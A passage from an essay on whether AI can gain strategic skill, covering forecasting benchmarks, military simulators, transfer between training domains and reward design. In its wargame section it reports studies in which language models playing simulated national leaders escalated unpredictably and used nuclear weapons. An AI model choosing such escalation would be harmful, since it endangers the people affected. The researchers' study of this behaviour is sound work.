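The professionals were slightly ahead of the bots in both 2026 seasons, but chance could easily produce a larger lead. They did better individually. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

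These tests can't detect small differences. The Metaculus report on the spring season compared the teams on 99 questions, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points. A test of that size can detect a true gap of about five points by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 2,600 questions, or nearly nine years of tournaments at three a year.

A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, which tests AI on prediction-market questions and on questions generated from data such as economic statistics and share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions, which often call for judgement about one-off events.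 In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the result, but its main objection is sound. *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on an estimate of how they would have done since. The institute concedes that extrapolating their performance is becoming less reliable, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

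A tie on the market questions is also weak evidence of equal skill, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's current price, which is itself a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none had reliably beaten that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so someone who copied the price would have done about as well as either.

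AI has made money on prediction markets, though. One developer used it to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. This doesn't contradict Dominus, because a bettor can pick the few questions where the price looks wrong, while a benchmark scores every answer. The developer told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken the easy money. Kalshi also has so many traders that some would have done very well by luck.

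### Has the forecasting prediction failed?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting. The prediction has not failed so far, since the best bots have only roughly caught up with a team of ten professionals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* nevertheless counts it among the predictions that have already failed or soon will.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that chance will keep AI from forecasting better than the best people may fail soon. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI could surpass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten calls the prediction a great test case. If AI stops improving at the level of the best people, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that chance sets the limit. If it keeps improving, then human forecasters were never near the limit.

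However, language models might also stall near the level of the best human forecasters because they learn mostly from human writing, even if much better forecasts are possible. Averaging the two teams' forecasts would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If the average were clearly more accurate than either team's forecasts alone, some of the error must have been avoidable.

Ordinary human forecasting leaves room to improve. A 2015 study, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But weather forecasts become useless after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, and political forecasts may have similar limits that nobody has measured.

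The evidence also covers only the near future. Forecasts in the Cup extend four months ahead, while alliances and weapons programmes take decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

### Forecasts that could guide a decision

A strategist needs to know what will happen if the government does one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary forecasting questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI had improved but was still behind the best superforecasters.

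Even an accurate answer to an "if" question can mislead. Suppose a government faces 100 crises, half of them dangerous and half mild, and sends troops mostly to the dangerous ones:

| | Crises with troops | Wars | Crises without troops | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 16 (40%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Mild | 10 | 0.5 (5%) | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| All | 50 | 16.5 (33%) | 50 | 9 (18%) |

(Half a war is an average over many such sets of crises.)

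Sending troops makes war less likely in both kinds of crisis. But war follows 33% of the time when the government sends troops and 18% when it doesn't, because it sends them to the more dangerous kind. A forecaster who knows only whether troops were sent, and predicts a 33% or 18% chance of war accordingly, is perfectly calibrated. A president who mistakes the difference for the effect of sending troops will keep them at home, which makes war more likely.

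Training on past events can't by itself teach a system what a different policy would have done, because history records only the policy that a government chose. A system that forecasts a war correctly gets a reward whether or not it understands what could have prevented the war. Chance sometimes provides a fair comparison, as when a close election brings one party to power instead of another, but governments seldom decide at random whether to invade.

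Cheap AI forecasts could still improve strategy. Predictions from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A general staff could request forecasts for hundreds of variations on a plan and have people examine the variations with surprising results.

### What military simulators model

Armed forces have long used simulated wars to compare plans. AFSIM, a program from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, models individual aircraft, missiles, radars and radio links, and calculates what detects what and which weapons hit. STORM, which the US Air Force and Navy use, models a whole campaign. In 2025, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory announced GenWar, a laboratory that connects language models to AFSIM so that planners can run wargames much faster.

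Simpler models of a campaign often calculate losses with equations that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. If Blue has $B$ soldiers, Red has $R$, and each soldier removes enemies at a rate of $b$ or $r$, then:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -bB \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -rR$$

It follows that $bB^2 - rR^2$ stays constant throughout the battle. If 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 600 equally effective Red soldiers to the end, Blue wins with $\sqrt{1000^2 - 600^2} = 800$ survivors, losing 200 soldiers to Red's 600. A system that practised against this model would quickly learn to concentrate its forces, which is sensible.

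But the result depends on $b$ and $r$. If each Red soldier is three times as effective as each Blue one, Red wins. These numbers have to account for training, morale, surprise and the quality of command, and nobody can measure all of that before a war. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) compared the equations with daily records from two of the largest battles of the Second World War. No version with constant rates fitted very well, and several quite different versions fitted about equally badly, so even detailed records of a real battle couldn't show which model was right.

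The US Defense Department requires its simulations to undergo validation, which checks how accurately a model represents the world for its intended use. Engineers can compare a simulated radar or missile with test results. For a whole war, they can compare parts of the model with past battles, but they often have to ask experienced officers whether the outcome looks plausible. If an AI found a strategy better than any officer's, the officers might well find it implausible and "correct" the simulator until the strategy stopped working. This would limit the AI to strategies that officers find plausible, the same kind of limit Silver and Sutton expect when people judge an action before seeing its results.

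A simulator that misjudges morale can reward a losing strategy. Russia's planners assumed in 2022 that Ukraine would collapse within days, and many American officials also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Both groups had good information about tank numbers but badly underestimated how hard Ukrainians would fight. A simulator with the same assumption would have favored Russia's failed plan.

### What a win in a wargame shows

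In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament in which players designed fleets for a science-fiction wargame. His program Eurisko had tested designs in simulated battles. Most players brought balanced fleets of fast ships. Eurisko's fleet had many slow, heavily armed ones, and it won. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again the next year with a new design.

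Eurisko had learned the game's rules better than any human player, but that skill would transfer to war only as far as the rules matched war. Similarly, a win in a military simulator shows only that a plan works against the simulator's opponents, under its assumptions. Simulators can still expose weaknesses, because a plan that loses even under favourable assumptions is probably bad.

Wargames with human players include more of what the equations leave out, but they are slow. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for a 2023 report, and the invasion failed in most of the games. Those games can show planners what they might run out of first, but 24 are far too few to train an AI on, and there is no real war over Taiwan to compare them with.

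Language models could play the people, which would make such games cheap to run. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, one model controlled all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing among 27 actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested tended to escalate in hard-to-predict ways, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

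Those models are now old, but newer ones don't seem more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three leading models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. The results depended heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost in games without a deadline, but it was much more aggressive and won most of its games with one.

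*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, although a strategist needs to predict how such leaders would differ.

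None of these researchers trained a model on the outcomes, and it is unclear what such training would teach. In Rivera and colleagues' game, one language model simulated the consequences of another's actions, so a system practising there would learn a language model's predictions about war. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no record to check those predictions against.

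### How good are human strategists?

One conclusion is that AI will gain little in strategy because nobody can practise it, and more computing doesn't produce more wars to learn from. AI can read every history of war, but so can a diligent officer, and the histories mostly contain what people already think.

The same facts can also lead to the opposite conclusion, that a rival might need only a modest improvement to beat human strategists. If nobody can practise strategy, those strategists haven't practised it either. They work in what Hogarth called a wicked environment, where feedback is often missing or misleading, so their confidence is poor evidence of skill.

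The psychologist Philip Tetlock provided the best evidence for this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about 20 years, he collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would increase, decrease or stay the same. On average, the experts did worse than if they had given each answer equal probability, and those who explained everything by one big idea did worst. Simple statistical rules that extended past trends easily beat the experts, and specialists were hardly better in their own subject than well-informed outsiders.

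Tetlock's study measured prediction rather than strategy, and a general may be bad at forecasting elections but good at choosing where to attack. Tetlock's later work also shows that people can get better at forecasting. He helped run the tournaments that identified the superforecasters, who got regular scores on questions that resolved within months. AI therefore has much less room to improve on the best human forecasters than on a typical adviser. But governments rarely put superforecasters in charge, so the typical adviser may be the more relevant comparison.

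A small gain in strategic skill can produce a large gain in power. Suppose two evenly matched countries compete in five major confrontations, and better advice raises one side's chance of winning each from 50% to 60%. Its chance of winning at least three then rises from 50% to 68%, though the advantage shrinks if the rival gets similar advice.

A country with better advice could hardly tell from five confrontations that its advice was better. It would still lose most of them about a third of the time, and a country with no advantage would win all five about 3% of the time. Leaders would have to base their trust in the system on its record in smaller matters, such as forecasts and logistics, and a good record there doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to go to war.

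Better advice is also useful only if leaders act on it. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* how close bots have come to the best human forecasters, but a ruler can ignore even an accurate forecast. Russia's leaders could have asked sceptical questions about Ukrainian morale without any AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't settle this dispute. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explicitly excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, which need deeper analysis. Their scepticism about forecasting applies to one part of political strategy, but it isn't a prediction about war.

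The second conclusion is more plausible for the parts of strategy that consist of many small judgements. AI already forecasts about as well as the best people over a few months, and it can check far more options than any staff. The first conclusion still holds for the largest decisions. An AI could give better advice on them than human strategists, whose advice is often poor, but it would have to reason from what people have recorded, without the millions of scored attempts that made AlphaZero so strong.

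## Whether skill carries over from checkable domains

Transfer is improvement on tasks a system did not train on, caused by training on other tasks. If practice at proofs and programs improved an AI's strategic skill as much as its skill at those tasks, it would hardly matter that nobody can rerun a war to test a strategy, because developers could train the AI wherever feedback is easiest to get. If nothing transferred, AI could pull far ahead of people mainly in domains with good feedback.

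A simple ratio shows where a result lies between these extremes. Let $s_B$ be a system's score in domain B before any practice, $s_B^A$ its score after practising domain A, and $s_B^B$ its score after practising B itself for as long:

$$T = \frac{s_B^A - s_B}{s_B^B - s_B}$$

If $T$ is 1, practising A helped with B as much as practising B did. If $T$ is 0, practising A didn't help with B, and if $T$ is negative, practising A made performance on B worse.

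Nobody can calculate this ratio for the domains where it matters most. Measuring the denominator requires an AI to practise strategy directly, and transfer was supposed to get around the difficulty of doing that. Measuring the numerator requires testing whether an AI has become a better strategist, and there are too few wars and elections for that. Researchers therefore study transfer on tasks with known answers, such as exam questions in law and medicine, which are only rough stand-ins for strategy.

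### Reasoning and knowledge

By practicing proofs, a system can learn habits of reasoning that are useful for planning an experiment or a campaign, such as splitting a problem into cases or going back after a mistake. But it can't learn from proofs how much fuel a tank burns, how a new alloy ages or whether a particular minister keeps promises. It has to get such facts from text, measurements or experience.

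In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to copy the reasoning and moves of a larger one playing simple two-player games against itself. The small model improved more on reasoning tests (28.5 points on logic puzzles, 18.9 on keeping track of objects and positions, and 13.2 on mathematics) than on knowledge tests (6.7 points). The games contained no science or law, so the knowledge gain probably came from making better use of facts the model already had.

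Strategic domains differ in how much they depend on reasoning and how much on information. An intruder who has a program's code can find many of its flaws by reasoning alone. A diplomat has to know what the other government wants, and if nobody has recorded it, better reasoning can only improve the diplomat's guesses.

### Models that practised one subject

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer by comparing 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, using 16 tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects, including medicine, law and finance. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had practised and fell by 3.19 points in the others. Models that had practised mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on programming, but lost 0.27 in the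 knowledge-heavy subjects.

A few models skew these averages. Outside the domains they had practised, three models lost more than 23 points each, while the other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. Still, 12 of the 18 got worse outside their own domains, so the typical result was a small loss. Eight also got worse in the domains they had practised, which suggests some of the training was poor.

The published models differed in their training data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming or knowledge-heavy subjects. None showed a statistically significant improvement on the other two areas combined. The copy trained on mathematics got better at programming but worse at knowledge-heavy questions. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions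 got better at mathematics but worse at questions of its own type.

Longer training widened the gap between the practised area and the rest, and larger models didn't close it. With a different starting model, mathematics practice did help elsewhere, but only by 1.4 points, compared with 6.5 in mathematics. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over inconsistently. They carry over easily between mathematics and programming, which use similar reasoning, but there is little sign that they carry over to law, finance and medicine. This is discouraging for strategy, which resembles law more than mathematics.

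However, some of the losses may be due to how the answers were marked. One model trained on finance scored 3.3% on a set of medical questions before its reinforcement learning and 1.3% afterwards. The answer to each question is yes, no or maybe, so random guessing should get about a third right. Scores that low probably mean that the marking program couldn't find an answer in the form it expected, so the drop is weak evidence that the model's medical reasoning got worse.

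### What simple games taught

The best-known evidence for transfer comes from simple games. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model with 4 billion parameters, previously trained only to continue text, played tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a trading game against itself. Its average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although it had practised no problems like those in the tests. Training it instead to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score to only 39.7%.

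Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning habits that the model used in both games and mathematics. Late in training, it worked through separate cases in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. In poker, for example, it compared what it would lose by folding with what it would lose by calling, and in an equation it tried one value of a variable after another. It calculated average winnings in 78% of games but used similar calculations in only 28% of mathematics solutions, where they are less often useful. Another AI model classified the reasoning, so these figures are approximate.

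The gain depended heavily on the starting model. When Liu and colleagues repeated the training on a model that had already learned to reason by copying a stronger one, the average rose by only 1.4 points, from 60.4% to 61.8%. This may explain much of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues, whose main experiment began with a smaller model from the same family. A model that has only learned to continue text can often reason better than it usually does, and many kinds of scored practice will bring out that ability. Later practice may teach more subject-specific skills.

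Some apparent transfer is just learning how to present an answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model that practised disproving false mathematical statements. It initially scored 13% on a standard mathematics test, largely because it didn't put its answers in the required form. Imitation raised the score to 55%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%, and that ten-point gain is better evidence of transfer than the earlier 42-point gain.

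A model can also learn things from games that are useless elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to win at cards by remembering that a king beats a queen.

Training on a wider variety of games seems to help. Li and colleagues had AI write 26 new games and checked each one by having a second model program it independently from the same rules. With the number of recorded games held fixed, a small model's average score rose from 59.1% after learning from four families of games to 63.5% after learning from 23. But the small model learned mostly by imitation. In the main experiment, copying a larger model raised its average by 17 points, and self-play added only 2.4.

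### From mathematics to open-ended requests

Training on mathematics can also improve answers that no program can check, but only up to a point. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model, changing only the questions and the source of the reward. Some copies were trained on mathematics with an automatic checker, and others on open-ended requests, such as chatbot requests, with a reward model trained on human preferences.

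| What the model practised | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Open-ended requests, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

(The last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older model.)

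By the ratio defined above, training on mathematics produced 45% of the possible gain on one test of open-ended requests and 71% on the other. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% and 65.0%, almost the same as the model trained only on mathematics. To improve further, the model needed a reward for the qualities the judge graded.

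No people judged these answers, and the AI judge may have favored the same kinds of answers as the reward model. With a different AI judge, the two trained models scored 8.9% and 21.9% on AlpacaEval, so their order stayed the same but their scores changed a great deal. Yin and colleagues also tested only single replies, and a helpful reply is much easier to produce than a plan that has to work for years.

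In the other direction, open-ended practice brought 93% of the gain in mathematics, although that model never saw a correct answer during practice. Hu and colleagues also found that practice on less structured subjects helped with mathematics. But *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that mathematics practice helped with every other subject tested, while practice on the others did little for mathematics or harmed it. It isn't yet clear which subjects are best to practise.

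A system might also learn how to learn from its mistakes. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), a model reads a first attempt at a problem and writes advice for the next one. Training the model only on mathematics also made its advice more useful in text-based games and on tests of following instructions. If this works with larger models and longer tasks, it could reduce the number of attempts needed in slow domains.

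Nearly all of these experiments used small models, but *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training a large recent model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks and testing it on six outside benchmarks. Compared with the original model on the same tasks, the trained model more often implemented the whole specification and based its tests on the requirements instead of on its own code. The training reward favoured both habits. They should carry over to other work that requires the same care, but such work is very different from diplomacy.

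### Building a reward where there is no checker

If skill carries over only partly, developers can try to create a reward in the domain where answers are hard to check. Three recent methods do this, and in each the standard for a good answer still comes mostly from people.

A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model mark each attempt against such a list and use the result as the reward. In the simplest version, item $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies that item and 0 if it doesn't:

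$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, three for asking about medicines and two for plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about medicines earns 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7. The judge checks several specific criteria instead of making one vague judgment, which makes its score more dependable. The best version of this method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and 7% higher on a set of difficult science questions than a method in which the judge simply rated each answer. These are relative gains, so a 31% improvement would raise a score of 40 to about 52.

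A rubric is a form of what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, so a model can't earn credit for a treatment that the rubric's author never considered. Doctors wrote HealthBench's criteria, so a higher score shows that a model meets doctors' standards more fully. Such a model could still be better than most doctors, who forget things when they are tired, but meeting these standards wouldn't lead it to medicine that doctors don't know.

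The limit can even be below the level of the best humans. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that ready-made AI judges and AI-written rubrics consistently underrated expert human writing relative to fluent model prose. A system trained on those scores would learn to write worse than the experts.

A learned verifier is a model that decides whether an answer matches a reference answer. Simple checking programs often fail at this because people can write the same answer in many ways, such as "one half", "0.5" and "50%". *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2026) found that training with such programs can get worse as developers add free-form questions from more subjects. The paper's verifier instead scores how likely the two answers are to agree, from 0 to 1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with a verifier of the same size outperformed a 72-billion-parameter model by 8.6%.

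Scoring a model's answers against reference answers lets it practise in any subject that has questions with known answers. The reference answers came from experts, web users and other language models, so the method can't score an answer to a question that nobody has solved. It also penalises a model that is right when the reference is wrong. The limit on what a model can learn is higher when the reference is a measurement, as it was for AlphaFold.

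JEPO, a method that Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, developed for long answers such as written proofs, needs no separate judge. Call the question $x$, the reference answer $y^*$ and the reasoning that the model writes before answering $z$. The model's chance of producing the reference answer is an average over all the reasoning it might write, and a mathematical rule called Jensen's inequality gives:

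$$\log \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

Training raises the right-hand side, which is easier to estimate from samples. If one line of reasoning gives the reference answer an 8% chance and another gives it 2%, the model learns to reason more like the first. JEPO worked as well as reinforcement learning with a checker on mathematics problems with short answers, and better on data that included long proofs, which the checker couldn't grade.

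JEPO is closer to imitation than the other two methods, because it rewards reasoning that leads to an answer somebody has already written. If the model found a shorter and better proof, the reasoning behind it would usually make the reference proof less likely and so receive a lower reward. The method can teach a model to work out on its own how to reach known results, but it does not directly reward surpassing them.

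### What the main positions predict

In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy expects AI to progress quickly on tasks whose answers can be checked, possibly beyond the top experts, and to keep lagging on creative and strategic tasks. He calls verifiability the most predictive feature of whether AI will learn a task, because it determines how far an AI can practise. For tasks that are hard to check, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skill carries over from checkable ones.

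Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects skill to carry over from checkable domains to others. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and said that it would very probably do all of a software engineer's coding work within one or two years. His remaining doubt was about tasks that can't be verified, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" that there was a reliable path to those, because he already saw substantial transfer to them from checkable tasks.

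Amodei reasons by analogy with earlier language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had specifically taught it, such as continuing a pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. He thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change as developers move from mathematics contests to many kinds of tasks. He expects that if he is wrong, AI will master the checkable tasks but only some of the others.

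Patel was not convinced. He asked why companies build separate practice environments to teach models to use office programs such as Slack if the models can learn on the fly. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, replied that the company wants enough variety for general skill to emerge and isn't trying to teach every skill. His answer is reasonable, but his company's value depends on this working.

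Others put more weight on general ability. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees with Amodei that models need checkable tasks for training, and that the resulting skills often carry over to other tasks, though less well. It adds that more of the world is checkable than people think, because many hard tasks have checkable parts. A Mars mission, for example, includes thousands of calculations about fuel and orbits, although getting them all right doesn't ensure that the mission is a good idea.

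The results of 2026 fit Karpathy's view best in research. AI has settled open problems in mathematics, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for their AI research projects and still wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected. AI has also roughly caught up with the best forecasters and has changed opinions more than elite debaters did. These results look like exceptions, but neither is clear evidence of transfer, because forecasting programs rely heavily on searching the news, and AI's lead in persuasion disappeared when researchers limited how fast and how much it could write.

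Li and colleagues' experiments give some support to Amodei's claim about variety, because more families of games produced more transfer. Yin and colleagues' results fit his less optimistic case, in which practice on checkable tasks helps with other tasks but only part of the gain carries over. The strong claim that general ability carries over by itself has the least support. In all these transfer experiments, the models started far below the best humans and stayed there, so none shows that practice in one domain can take a system past human level in another.

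Large models might behave differently, but outsiders can't easily tell because the leading companies don't publish all the tasks they train their models on. If a new model is better at legal analysis, the improvement could come from skill carried over from mathematics or from thousands of rubrics written by lawyers. A company could find out which by leaving one subject out of a large model's reinforcement learning and then testing the model on it, as Hu and colleagues did with small models.
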